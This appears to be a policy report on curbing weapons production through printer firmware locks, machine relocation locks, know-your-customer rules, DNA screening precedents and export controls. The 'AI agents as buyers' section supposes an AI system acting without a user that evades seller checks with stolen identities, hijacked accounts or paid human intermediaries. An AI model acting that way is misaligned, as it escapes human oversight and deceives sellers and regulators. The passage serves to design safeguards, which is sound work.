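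Russia should be a good test of these locks, because Western and Japanese machine tools have kept arriving there despite sanctions. But no one appears to have published figures on how many of these machines had locks, or how many failed to run. *High Priority for War*, an investigation by the Ukrainian group StateWatch, found that at least $1.2 million of equipment from DMG Mori's Polish factory reached Russia between the 2022 invasion and November 2024. At the prices Haas charges for a compact five-axis mill, that would be fewer than ten machines. Customs data of this kind record deliveries, but don't show whether a machine was locked when it arrived.

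UNITED24 Media's *How Banned Japanese CNC Machine Tools Secretly Flow Into Russia's War Machine* describes an offer that a Russian machine tool company made in July 2025 to OKBM Afrikantov, which builds nuclear reactors for Russian ships. Traders would probably struggle to find customers if most diverted machines never worked, so continued trade is weak evidence that locks have not disabled most of them. It is also possible that few of the traded machines had locks.

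Even a perfectly reliable relocation lock would miss much of Russia's capacity. According to StateWatch's *Verstaty dlia Iskanderiv*, Russia imported virtually all its CNC machine tools before the invasion, and a photograph from 2017 shows rows of Japanese Okuma machines at the Kalashnikov arms plant. The lock would not disable machines like these because their owners had no need to move them. StateWatch also reports that Western controllers now reach Russia inside Chinese-built machines, which a Western builder's lock would not cover.

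Machine builders could fill much of this gap in the evidence by publishing how many machines they sold with locks and how many unlocking requests they refused. Until they do, the case for relocation locks rests mainly on how the locks are designed.

### Who holds the key

Signing helps protect owners from outsiders, such as the intruders who used corrupted firmware at Polish wind and solar farms. But a blocking mandate also has to keep out code that the owner has chosen.

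Many personal computers let their owners add signing keys, and a printer could do the same. An owner could then approve open-source firmware, while an intruder without the owner's key could not install anything. This would preserve most of the security benefit, but it would not satisfy a regulator who wanted to prevent gun printing, because the owner could also approve firmware without a file check. Owner keys would therefore reduce the conflict between security and control, but no choice of key holder removes it completely.

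The conflict is sharpest for open-source firmware. Volunteers maintain Marlin and Klipper, two widely used programs for 3D printers, and owners install them to fix faults, add hardware or keep a printer useful after its manufacturer stops supporting it. Both programs use version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which generally requires a company that sells consumer products containing the software to give buyers what they need to install modified versions. A manufacturer that built its printer on this firmware might therefore be unable to comply with both the licence and a law requiring a lock. It could write its own firmware instead, but that would be expensive for a small company.

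Legislators amended California's bill to try to accommodate independent software. EFF complained in June 2026 that the amendments allowed an open-source program only if it contained approved blocking software, and that the standards were too vague for volunteers to meet. Adafruit, an electronics company, raised a similar objection to New York's proposal. Tom's Hardware's *Adafruit pushes back against NY state's sweeping ban on 3D printing guns* reports the company's complaint that the bill covered open-source firmware and offline machines, and would penalise sellers who cannot control what happens after a sale.

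Locks can also make repair harder. Bambu Lab puts keys in some accessories, and its printers check that these parts are genuine before using them. The company says the check is for safety, because a bad part could damage the printer or injure someone. But it can also prevent an independent repairer from fitting a cheaper substitute. EFF expects New York's law to help manufacturers lock in their customers, and notes that the state's working group is not required to include consumer safeguards.

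A legislature could reduce these drawbacks by requiring manufacturers to sign independent firmware that keeps the file check, or to let owners install any firmware once support for a printer ends. But someone would have to pay to test each independent version, and unlocking old printers would recreate the stock of unrestricted machines that the law was meant to shrink.

### The crime that California dropped

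A June 2026 draft of AB 2047 made it a misdemeanour to knowingly disable or get around a printer's blocking technology with intent to manufacture firearms. According to the Senate Committee on Public Safety, the draft also covered anyone who knowingly sold modified versions of approved printers to help people make guns unlawfully.

*The Dangers of California's Legislation to Censor 3D Printing*, an EFF article, overstated the risk to ordinary owners when it argued that the bill's crime of disabling the technology would effectively outlaw third-party open-source firmware. From the first draft, that crime required intent to make firearms, so a person who changed firmware to print brackets would not have committed it. EFF had a stronger case about sellers. The first draft did not require criminal intent from someone who sold modified printers, so it could have caught a shop that installed open-source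 firmware for its customers. Legislators later added an intent requirement for sellers.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, contains no such crime. Legislators apparently removed it in the amendments of July 2, two days after a committee hearing. Once the sales ban begins, an owner can replace the firmware on an approved printer without violating AB 2047. It would be unlawful to sell that printer without working blocking technology, or to use it to make a gun without a licence. Federal copyright law also restricts breaking some software locks, with exemptions that include certain repairs.

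The deleted crime would therefore have mattered mainly when someone had disabled the check but not yet made a gun. Police could have acted earlier in such cases, but they would have needed evidence of intent. Changing firmware is weak evidence by itself, since many hobbyists do it to get better prints. Gun files and purchased gun parts in the same house would make a stronger case.

Another change, which affects far more people, removed the June draft's exemption for private sales of printers that their owners had bought before the state published its list of approved models. EFF had called this exemption "a clear win". Under the enacted law, the Department of Justice may create further exceptions. Without one for these sales, owners of older printers could keep using them but could not lawfully sell them in California after the ban begins.

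### One key for many machines

If all of a manufacturer's printers accept firmware signed with the same key, someone who stole that key could sign malicious firmware for all of them. Four companies ship nearly nine-tenths of entry-level printers, so a handful of keys could cover most new machines. This concentration makes a mandate easier to enforce, but it also increases the damage a stolen key could do.

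A stolen private key is hard to replace when the matching public key is permanently stored in each chip. A manufacturer can prepare by storing several public keys in each machine at the factory, so that it can retire one if the matching private key leaks. It can also keep private keys on dedicated offline hardware and require several employees to approve each signature.

Malicious code can get a valid signature even if the signing key stays secret. In the SolarWinds attack, uncovered in 2020, intruders inserted code into the company's network-management software before the company signed an update. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and its signature correctly showed that it came from SolarWinds.

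Firmware signing limits the harm an intruder can do by taking over an update server. An intruder who can't get code signed could withhold updates, but machines would reject altered firmware. Signing doesn't prevent an intruder who controls a print-job server from sending unwanted jobs, because those jobs can run on genuine firmware. *Bambu Lab 3D Printers Become Possessed, Raising Questions about the Cloud* reports that some printers were damaged by a fault that resent customers' old jobs.

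Dependence on a server can also cause problems when the server is working. UT Austin's *Bambu 3D Printers* explains why Bambu's software stopped working on the university's networks. Printer control needed an internet address that relied on systems run by Alibaba, a Chinese company, and the university blocks those systems under state security rules. If every print needed a server's approval, a similar block would stop all printing.

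The extra risk from a signed-firmware mandate would vary by manufacturer. Bambu Lab's printers already rely on central keys, so the rule would change little for them. A company that now lets owners install any firmware would have to start protecting a valuable signing key, possibly without the staff to do it well. A remote off-switch would add further risk for every brand, because an intruder could use it too. Relocation locks that work without a network connection avoid that danger.

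### Which machines a manufacturer could lock

| Machine | Could the manufacturer lock it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| New proprietary printer, connected | Yes | The owner may disconnect it |
| New proprietary printer, offline | Yes, at the factory | The library of prohibited files goes out of date |
| Older proprietary printer, connected | Only through an update | The owner may refuse the update |
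| Older proprietary printer, offline | Rarely | The manufacturer cannot reach it |
| Self-built printer with open-source firmware | No | The owner controls the firmware |
| New high-end mill | Yes, including a relocation lock | The builder must handle moves and resales |
| Older mill | Sometimes, during service | The owner may use independent engineers |

A new proprietary printer can verify signatures without an internet connection because the public key is already in its chip. An offline printer could therefore keep its file check indefinitely. Its owner could update the library of prohibited designs from a memory card, as Bambu Lab already allows for firmware, but might choose not to. A printer that stopped working without regular updates would solve that problem, but it would burden schools, laboratories and others who keep machines offline for good reasons.

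Printers already sold are much harder to reach. Bambu Lab has let owners keep their old firmware or return to it, and that firmware still has a valid signature. A manufacturer could make new printers reject earlier versions, but a printer that never receives the update will keep working as before. Geerling disconnected his printer from the internet and stopped updating it. If updates bring new restrictions, more owners may do the same and also miss security fixes.

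Self-built printers have no manufacturer to hold the signing key. A law could require sellers to lock their circuit boards to approved firmware, but similar boards go into many other machines.

For large mills, the most practical time for a builder to add a lock is during installation or a service visit. The builder could make fitting a lock to a recent machine a condition of further support, and a factory that depends on that support would probably accept. Workshops that use independent engineers would have little reason to agree to the lock.

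## Know-your-customer rules for machines, parts and services

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a seller to establish who a buyer is, and sometimes what the purchase is for, before supplying it. Banks follow rules of this kind to prevent money laundering. A seller can ask what an object is for, while file-checking software has to infer this from the object's shape. A machine's owner also cannot remove a KYC rule by installing different firmware. However, a customer can lie, and the seller may not know enough to notice.

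### Identity, purpose and suspicious orders

KYC rules can give sellers three separate duties. Verifying identity means confirming that the customer is a real person or company and is who they claim to be. Checking purpose means asking what the order is for and judging whether the answer fits the goods. Reporting means telling the authorities about suspicious orders, including those the seller has refused.

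A person with a genuine passport and no criminal record will pass an identity check whatever they intend, but the check gives police a name to follow up later. Sellers who also ask what the order is for could stop it before filling it, if they can recognise an implausible answer. If someone reads the reports that sellers file, police can connect orders placed with different sellers.

How well each duty works also depends on what the customer is buying.

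| Point of sale | Verifying identity | Checking purpose | Reporting suspicious orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine | Records only the first owner | Weak, because the machine has so many honest uses | Weak, because few purchases look unusual |
| A job for a contract manufacturer | Links a particular part to a person and an address | Better, because staff can compare the part with the answer | Police can get the design as well as the name |
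| A critical material or part | Records every repeat purchase | Strong if the item has few uses | Strong if sellers know what quantities are normal |

Suppose a proper check costs $20. That would add about 10% to the price of a $199 printer, but only about 0.015% to the price of a compact five-axis mill. The mill's builder can also see on delivery whether the buyer has the workshop they described. Someone buying a printer can truthfully say it is for household repairs, then decide a year later to print a gun, when the shop is no longer in contact with them.

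California's upcoming rule on gun barrels will require identity checks and record-keeping for a part that has few uses outside guns. A similar rule for plastic filament or steel bar would collect records on nearly every workshop in the state, because these materials have many ordinary uses.

### Checks at contract manufacturers

Large contract manufacturers already question their customers, mostly to comply with export law. Xometry, an American online marketplace that passes jobs to machine shops, asks customers whether export rules cover their parts when they request a quote and again when they pay. According to Xometry's *Drawing discrepancies in ITAR, EAR and CUI*, the company puts a job on hold if the customer declares nothing but the drawing contains ambiguous wording about export restrictions. The hold lasts until someone responsible at the customer's firm supplies an export classification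 or confirms by email that no export control applies.

This procedure should be good at catching honest mistakes, such as a purchasing clerk who overlooks a warning on a defence company's drawing. It's much less useful against someone with harmful plans, who is unlikely to put a warning on the drawing. The terms of sale for Stratasys's parts-making business (Stratasys, 2016) likewise make the customer responsible for complying with export law.

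Some companies also refuse certain products. Protolabs Network prohibits weapons and weapon parts in its *Legal information*, and asks customers who are unsure to get in touch before uploading a file. Such policies take judgement to apply. In *Question regarding unclear content policy*, a customer asks the printing service i.materialise whether it would accept two parts for airsoft, a hobby that uses replica guns firing plastic pellets. The customer says that the policy mentions real firearms and the weapons industry but not airsoft, and that the parts don't resemble a weapon. Staff knew what the parts were for only because the customer told them.

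American registration rules apply to manufacturers instead of their customers. A company that makes an item on the US Munitions List, the government's list of defence articles, generally has to register with the State Department, even if it never exports. Xometry is registered, as is Stratasys' parts business. The government learns from registration which companies do military work, but a registered company does not have to find out why each customer wants a part.

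The list also no longer covers many ordinary guns. *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021), from the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS), deals with the firearms and ammunition removed from the list in March 2020. Companies that make those guns for sale still need a federal firearms licence. A machine shop that unknowingly makes one component of a weapon may not realise that any of these rules could apply.

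### New York's background-check bill

In October 2023, a New York bill proposed criminal background checks for people buying 3D printers. It died at the end of 2024, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08132* (2023). A legislator introduced it again in January 2025, and it appears never to have left committee.

New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A2228* (2025) would apply to any 3D printer that can make a firearm or a firearm component. The retailer would ask the state for the buyer's criminal history, and the state would have 15 business days to review it. The retailer could not sell to anyone whose record would disqualify them from holding a gun licence. Almost any 3D printer can make some gun component, so the bill would cover nearly the whole market. If New Yorkers buy printers in proportion to their share of the American population, imports from China alone would lead to about 110,000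 checks a year.

All3DP's *Background Check to Buy a 3D Printer* notes that the 2023 bill did not mention private sales. The bill also did not make clear whose record the state would check when a school or company bought a printer. On the Senate's website, a self-described felon commented that his son, who was interested in robotics, kept asking for a printer, and that his wife could buy one for him.

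Known cases suggest the check would have stopped some people and missed others. A shop would have had to refuse the convicted felon who made guns in Wisconsin. Luigi Mangione might well have passed. Many teenagers might have passed too, because the bill sets no minimum age. A criminal record is weak evidence of what someone plans to make, and the bill doesn't require anyone to ask.

### The exemption for licensed gunsmiths

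Under New York's 2026 law, by contrast, only gun businesses with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence will be able to buy a machine without blocking technology once the sales ban begins. The buyer must write to the attorney general before the purchase. The attorney general then verifies the two licences and, if they are valid, must authorise the sale in writing.

Checking a buyer this way takes a shop little effort, because other officials have already vetted the licence holder and the shop only needs to see the attorney general's letter. The law lets anyone harmed by an unlawful sale sue, which gives shops a good reason to ask for the letter. But the attorney general does not ask what the machine will make, and the exemption creates no duty to report suspicious requests.

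The choice of licences is odd because a hospital or an aerospace supplier could not use this exemption, even if blocking software kept rejecting its harmless parts. A state could use the same procedure for them by accepting other credentials, such as a medical device registration or an aviation certificate.

*As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* reports that New York police will also have to tell the state when they recover printed guns. If the police recorded the make of the printer and where the owner got it, officials could count how many of these printers came from shops, which would show how much checking customers in shops could achieve.

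### DNA synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order are the closest precedent for contract manufacturing, since they too receive a digital design from a stranger and mail back a physical product. In 2006, journalists from The Guardian ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a home address. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* suggests that the resulting controversy may have helped persuade governments and companies to start screening.

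*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and how an executive order made the revised guidance a condition of research funding. Another executive order reversed this in 2025.

The White House issued the present policy on November 5, 2026. It applies to people and organisations with federal life sciences funding, who will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The same goes for benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from a non-profit security organisation, suppliers must:

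- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers;
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the older system relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances, whereas NIST will now test the screeners.

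Under the older system, DNA suppliers had to assess the customer's identity for every order, but generally had to verify legitimacy only if the order contained a sequence of concern, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025). The center's companion guide for machine makers, also titled *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2024), applied the legitimacy check to people who ordered a benchtop synthesiser. Stricter treatment of machine buyers makes sense, because a supplier can judge each DNA order as it arrives but may never see what a customer makes on their own machine. The new policy goes further and requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

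The policy does not cover private laboratories or individuals without federal money. Its other weaknesses would also arise in regulating 3D printers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, cites a warning from Kevin Esvelt of MIT that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that many benchtop machines are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it.

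Congress could extend screening to all companies that sell synthetic DNA to American customers. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would do this, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that an open letter in June 2026 also called for mandatory screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

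The evidence is better for screening software than for customer checks. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that recently updated tools performed well against AI-redesigned sequences, though new methods will still be necessary. No one appears to have published how many dangerous orders customer checks have stopped. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests that fewer do so now.

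### Explosives precursors in the European Union

The EU applies KYC rules to ordinary chemicals that people can misuse to make explosives. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced a weaker law from 2013 and has applied since February 1, 2021, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148*. The regulation bars the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, but lets each country issue licences for some of them. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 17 countries with a ban and eight with a licensing system. Some of the licensing systems cover only a few substances.

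Businesses can still buy the restricted chemicals, but the seller must ask for proof of identity for the individual acting for the customer, the customer's line of business, and the intended use. Sellers must keep this information for 18 months. Sellers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours, whether or not the sale goes through. The regulation's examples of grounds for suspicion include a customer who cannot explain the intended use or wants an unusual quantity.

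It is hard to say how many attacks this has prevented. The European Commission lists attacks with homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019. All happened after the 2013 law began to apply, so that law left gaps. None of the listed attacks happened after the stricter rules took effect, but the Commission offers them as examples, not as a complete count. Terrorists may also have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. The Commission had to evaluate the regulation by February 2026 and was still working on the evaluation in November 2025. The most useful figures would be how many of the sellers' reports led police to a plot and how many concerned harmless customers.

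### What carries over to manufacturing

Both precedents depend on a list of dangerous things. A DNA supplier compares an order with known dangerous sequences, and a chemical seller knows which products the law restricts. Gun parts could be put on such a list, but most mechanical parts could not. Without a list, a contract manufacturer would have to question every customer about every part or rely on its staff to notice strange orders.

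Chemicals and DNA also run out, so a buyer who needs more must return to a seller, who can notice that the quantity has grown. A printer lasts for years, and its owner can buy plastic for it from any shop. KYC rules at the sale of a machine therefore give the seller only one chance to identify a suspicious buyer.

Other features would transfer well. A contract manufacturer could verify every customer's identity and ask about purpose only when a part looked unusual, as DNA suppliers did under the older American framework. Small machine shops could send reports to a national contact point. Governments could also use their purchasing to encourage customer checks, for example by requiring defence contractors to order parts only from manufacturers that verify their customers. Inspectors could place test orders for harmless parts that closely resemble restricted ones and see which manufacturers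 ask questions. These tests would provide evidence of how well the checks work, which both precedents largely lack.

A public list of certified manufacturers would help bad actors work out which companies to try. Monrad and colleagues want screening policies to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. The new American DNA policy includes a public list of approved suppliers, which honest buyers need, but any supplier missing from it is an obvious one for bad actors to try. The problem would be worse in manufacturing, where far more companies compete for orders and many would never apply for certification.

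### A cat feeder from four suppliers

Suppose someone designs an automatic cat feeder and orders its parts wherever they are cheapest. A 3D-printing service makes the plastic hopper. A lathe shop turns a short steel shaft with a flat on one end, and a sheet-metal company cuts an aluminium plate with six holes. An electronics shop sells the motor, a timer and two bearings. The designer then assembles the feeder on a kitchen table.

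Only the designer has the drawing of the whole product. The printing service sees a funnel that could hold coffee beans, screws or birdseed. The lathe shop sees a rod that would fit thousands of machines. The plate could be a mounting for almost anything, and the electronics shop may sell the same motor a hundred times a day. If the lathe shop asked what the rod was for, the designer could truthfully say it was "a part for a dispenser", but the shop could not confirm this or learn much from it.

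Buying parts from several suppliers is not suspicious. Few shops print plastic, turn steel and also sell motors, and companies often divide work to get a better price or keep a new product secret.

A purpose check at a single seller works when the product needs at least one distinctive part. If a customer building a cat feeder bought from four sellers, and one of them supplied a component used only in cat feeders, that seller would know what the customer was making. If every part were ordinary, all four could do their checks perfectly and still not know.

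An online marketplace may see more of a customer's design than the shops that work for it. If the designer uploaded the hopper, shaft and plate to one marketplace, it might send each file to a different shop, but its staff could look at all three. A duty on marketplaces would therefore reveal more than the same duty on each shop, until customers began splitting their orders among several marketplaces.

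### Shared records, privacy and trade secrets

The remaining way to see the whole product is to combine the sellers' records. Suppose the manufacturers in a region receive 5,000 orders a month from 1,000 customers, who each place five. Checking every pair of orders for parts that fit together would take about 12.5 million comparisons. If the manufacturers have verified their customers' identities, an analyst needs to compare only orders from the same customer, which leaves 10 pairs per customer, or 10,000 in total. Software could handle either number, but comparing all 12.5 million pairs would produce many accidental matches, because shafts and holes come in standard sizes.

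Verified identity therefore makes shared records far more useful but also more intrusive. A combined record could reveal that a customer had ordered parts for a medical aid or that a car maker was developing a new door lock. A database of every design would be a valuable target for industrial spies. Manufacturers that shared customers' names could also breach competition law.

They could share only refused orders, which would involve far less data. However, this would miss the cat feeder, since no one would refuse any of its parts. It could also spread one company's mistake. If a cautious printing service turned away the airsoft customer and recorded a "weapons" refusal, other manufacturers might reject that person's harmless orders for years.

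A better arrangement would leave each design with the manufacturer that received it. An independent body would hold only the customer's verified identity, the date and the type of part, and police would need a court order to get the design from the manufacturer. Manufacturers would still report suspicious orders directly to a national contact point, as companies do under the EU's chemical rules. The independent body's records would help police reconstruct a project once they had a suspect, but they would rarely uncover a project on their own, because a funnel, a shaft and a plate would raise no more suspicion in a database than in a shop.

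Manufacturers would also have to keep the designs long enough for police to ask for them. That conflicts with schemes like the one Ghazi Asgar and colleagues built, which deletes each slab of a design after printing it. The American DNA policy requires eight years, which would be a long time to store someone else's design for an unreleased product. A shorter period, such as the EU's 18 months for chemical sales, would reduce the risk of theft, but police might lose evidence about a slow project.

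### AI agents as buyers

An AI agent like those in Zhang's imagined medical-device order could also place orders. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows software agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The agent itself is not a party to the contract, so the seller should verify the identity of the customer, meaning the person or company the agent acts for.

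The company that runs an AI agent is a poor substitute for the user in a manufacturer's customer records. One AI company might place orders for a million users, and the records would show a single buyer ordering every kind of product. The agent would have to give the manufacturer a verified identity for the user. The EU's chemical rules deal with a similar problem by requiring proof of identity for the individual who represents a corporate customer.

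The seller should also check that the customer authorised the purchase. Customers could sign a digital mandate that limits what their AI agent may buy, for example "plastic parts, up to $500, delivered to this office". The seller would check the signature and refuse anything outside the limits. This would catch an agent that misunderstood its instructions, and some thieves who took over an account. It would not show that the parts were harmless, because a customer with bad intentions can sign a mandate too.

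A customer's purpose is the hardest detail to verify. A nervous customer may give themselves away by failing to explain an order, but an AI agent can produce a fluent explanation for almost any part and answer follow-up questions in seconds. An agent may also repeat its user's false explanation without detecting that it is false. Sellers would have to rely more on evidence that takes time to build up, such as a company's premises, its trading history and whether the part resembles its earlier orders. This would disadvantage new businesses and private inventors, who have no such history.

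For an unusual order, the seller could telephone the customer on a number it had already verified, rather than one the agent supplied. If a manufacturer received 10,000 orders from agents each month and flagged 0.5% of them, ten-minute calls would take a little over eight hours a month. A large company could manage that, but a false-alarm rate ten times higher would take up about half of one employee's working time.

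Agents will probably also make split orders more common. A person might not bother to compare 50 shops for every part of a cat feeder, but an agent could do it in minutes and order each part from the cheapest. Police would then learn even less from someone's use of several suppliers. Linking those orders would require every agent to pass on the same verified identity, which gives customers who value their privacy a reason to choose agents that don't.

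An AI system acting without any user would have no identity of its own to give a seller. It could use a stolen one, take over an established customer's account or pay someone to place the order. A paid helper who didn't know what the part was for might pass every check without lying. The seller would then at least have a real person's name, and police could find that person and ask who had hired them.

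## Export controls on machine tools, metal printers and design files

Export controls let a government decide whether a sale goes ahead, a decision that know-your-customer rules leave to the seller. The government can check a buyer against intelligence that no machine shop has. But the controls apply only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreign person, so they mainly affect foreign states and their arms makers and have little effect on someone with a printer at home.

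### How a control list works

Governments negotiate most of their export control lists in informal groups called regimes. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and large drones. Each member writes the agreed entries into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. *The Commerce Control List*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), gives the American version as of August 2026.

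Suppose an American dealer receives an order for a mill from a company abroad. The dealer first compares the mill with the technical thresholds on the control list. If the mill meets one, the dealer looks up the reasons for control in that entry, such as national security or nuclear non-proliferation, and checks a country chart to see which destinations need a licence for each reason. The dealer must also check the buyer against the Entity List, which names companies and institutes to whom sales generally need a licence, even for goods below every threshold. If the sale needs a licence, officials approve it, refuse it or attach conditions.

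No list can anticipate every dangerous sale, so many governments also have catch-all rules. These require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or officials have told the exporter, that the item may go to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. Brockmann and Kelley (2018), in *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, report that national officials often pointed to catch-all rules as a way to control 3D printers. They found no public information on whether any government had ever used one for that purpose. Catch-all rules also depend on the exporter or officials knowing where the machine will end up, which a buyer using a front company tries to hide.

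### Five-axis machine tools

Entry 2B001 covers the most precise machine tools. For a mill that can move five or more axes together, the main test is "unidirectional positioning repeatability", which measures how closely the machine returns to the same position each time it approaches from the same direction. The threshold depends on how far the axis travels.

| Travel of the axis | Repeatability that triggers the entry |
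|---|---|
| Less than 1 m | 0.9 micrometres or better |
| 1 m to less than 4 m | 1.4 micrometres or better |
| 4 m or more | 6.0 micrometres or better |

A machine tool meets the accuracy criterion for export control if at least one straight-line axis meets its threshold. The strictest threshold is more than a hundred times finer than the 0.1 mm tolerance in the *MillBill* tests, although the accuracy of a finished part also depends on the cutter, the clamping and the temperature of the workshop. A builder can rate a whole model by averaging measurements from five machines. If a model misses a threshold by 0.7 micrometres or less, the builder has to confirm its accuracy every 18 months.

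Ordinary five-axis mills fall outside this entry, but entry 2B201, which exists for nuclear reasons, covers most mills that can move five axes together, whatever their precision. The main exception is for very large mills with poor accuracy. An American dealer therefore needs a licence to send an ordinary five-axis mill to China, but not to Germany. Another entry, 2B008, covers rotary tables with two axes that can move together while the mill cuts, so a buyer cannot avoid the controls by importing a three-axis mill and the table separately.

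Many less precise machines are on the list only for anti-terrorism reasons, so they need a licence for few destinations. But since 2022 the United States has required a licence for everything on the list that goes to Russia.

These thresholds are easy to apply, but they measure what a machine can do, not what its owner wants to make. A car supplier and a missile factory may order the same mill, so the decision often depends mainly on how much officials know about the buyer.

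### The American entry for metal printers

Until recently, export controls covered few 3D printers. Brockmann and Kelley explain that export control regimes usually control production equipment only if its maker "specially designed" it for a controlled product. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime's definition, a machine that can also make other things is not "specially designed", so this criterion does not cover general-purpose printers. In 2016, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control one narrow type of metal printer used to make gas turbine engine parts.

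Some metal printers had needed an export licence because of their lasers. In December 2017, Wassenaar members raised the power threshold for controlling certain lasers from 200 to 500 watts. According to Brockmann and Kelley, this unintentionally removed controls on a range of lasers used in printers. People revising a control on a component can lift it for one product by accident when they have other products in mind.

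The United States added a broader entry, 2B910, on September 6, 2024. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a metal printer needs a licence if it has all four of these features:

- a laser, electron beam or electric arc that fuses the metal;
- an atmosphere of inert gas, or a vacuum;
- a camera or other sensor that travels with the beam and watches the metal as it melts;
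- a control system that uses the sensor's readings to adjust the beam, its path or the machine's settings during the build.

The fourth feature excludes many machines. A printer whose camera only records the build for later inspection is not covered, even if it makes good metal parts. The bureau's stated aim was to control next-generation printers, whose precision could allow military capabilities that standard metal printers cannot realistically provide. The entry may therefore slow improvements in advanced weapons, but it leaves buyers largely unaffected if standard metal printers are good enough for their purposes.

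The fourth criterion originally contained a wrong cross-reference, "2B010.c", which the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected to "2B910.c" in December 2024. The criteria had not changed again by August 2026, when eCFR last updated the list.

The licence requirement applies worldwide, but the chance of getting a licence varies greatly.

| Destination | Licensing policy |
|---|---|
| Country Group A:1, mostly Wassenaar members allied with the United States | Presumption of approval |
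| Groups D:1 and D:5, which cover countries of national security concern, including China and Russia, and those under American arms embargoes | Presumption of denial |
| All other countries | Case by case |

A new exception removes the need for a licence when the printer goes to a country that has adopted equivalent controls. The bureau lists eligible countries on its website and adds more as they adopt such controls. This gives allies a commercial reason to join, because their companies can then buy American printers without a licence. The exception also let the United States act before Wassenaar had agreed to the entry, which could take a very long time because Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member. The European Union added metal printers to its own dual-use list in 2025.

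If an American company shares controlled know-how with a foreign employee inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. For the know-how and software behind these printers, the rule requires a licence only if the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in a country from groups D:1 or D:5. It exempts employees who already had access when it took effect.

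### Robots and machining software

Most industrial robots, such as those that weld car doors, face hardly any export restrictions because they fall outside the specialised categories that are controlled. Entry 2B007 covers robots built to work safely around explosive munitions, withstand very high doses of radiation, or operate above 30,000 metres. Entry 2B207 covers robots built to handle high explosives, and another entry covers remote manipulators for radioactive work.

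Robots that use sensor readings to change their own programs while working are controlled under entry 2B997, but only for anti-terrorism reasons. An AI system could use these robots more flexibly than any others, yet the controls on them are far looser than those on five-axis mills. This made sense when officials worried mainly about precision, but makes less sense if the concern is a factory that can run without people. A stricter entry would be expensive to enforce, however, because so many robots are harmless.

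The controls treat software similarly. Entry 2D002 covers software that lets a controller coordinate more than four axes at once. But a note to entry 2D001 exempts programs that write the machining code for individual parts, which is what the *MillBill* system does. American rules also generally exclude software that anyone can download, such as LinuxCNC. Export controls can therefore keep a precise mill out of a country, but they do little to restrict the programming skill that AI now supplies.

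### Toshiba, Kongsberg and quieter submarines

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee, CoCom. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine shipped eight large propeller-milling machines, four with nine axes and four with five, to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the controllers. CoCom rules banned the sale of such machines, so the sellers described the first four on the Japanese licence application as simpler models that coordinated only two axes.

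The deception worked until an employee of a Japanese trading company reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. Japan later convicted the company and two of its managers, and the United States banned the company's products for three years.

American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to track. The timing only partly supports this claim, because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the new machines could have made much difference. A ring of Americans spying for Moscow had already warned it how easily the US Navy could follow its submarines. Norwegian police also found that companies in other Western countries had earlier sold advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union.

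This case is strong evidence that a false specification can get a machine past a technical threshold, because no one in the licensing office saw the machine. It is much weaker evidence of how much harm the sale did. It also suggests that the controls had been a real obstacle, since the Soviet Union went to considerable trouble to get around them and apparently could not build equally good machines itself at the time.

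### The Haas settlements

In January 2025, the American machine tool builder Haas settled two cases over sales to Russian and Chinese organisations. OFAC (2025), the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Haas Automation to Pay Over $2.5 Million in Combined Civil Penalties* (2025) describe the settlements.

| Agency | What Haas supplied | Value | Penalty |
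|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | One CNC machine, 13 orders of spare parts and seven unlock codes, all for sanctioned Russian entities | About $98,096 | $1,044,781 |
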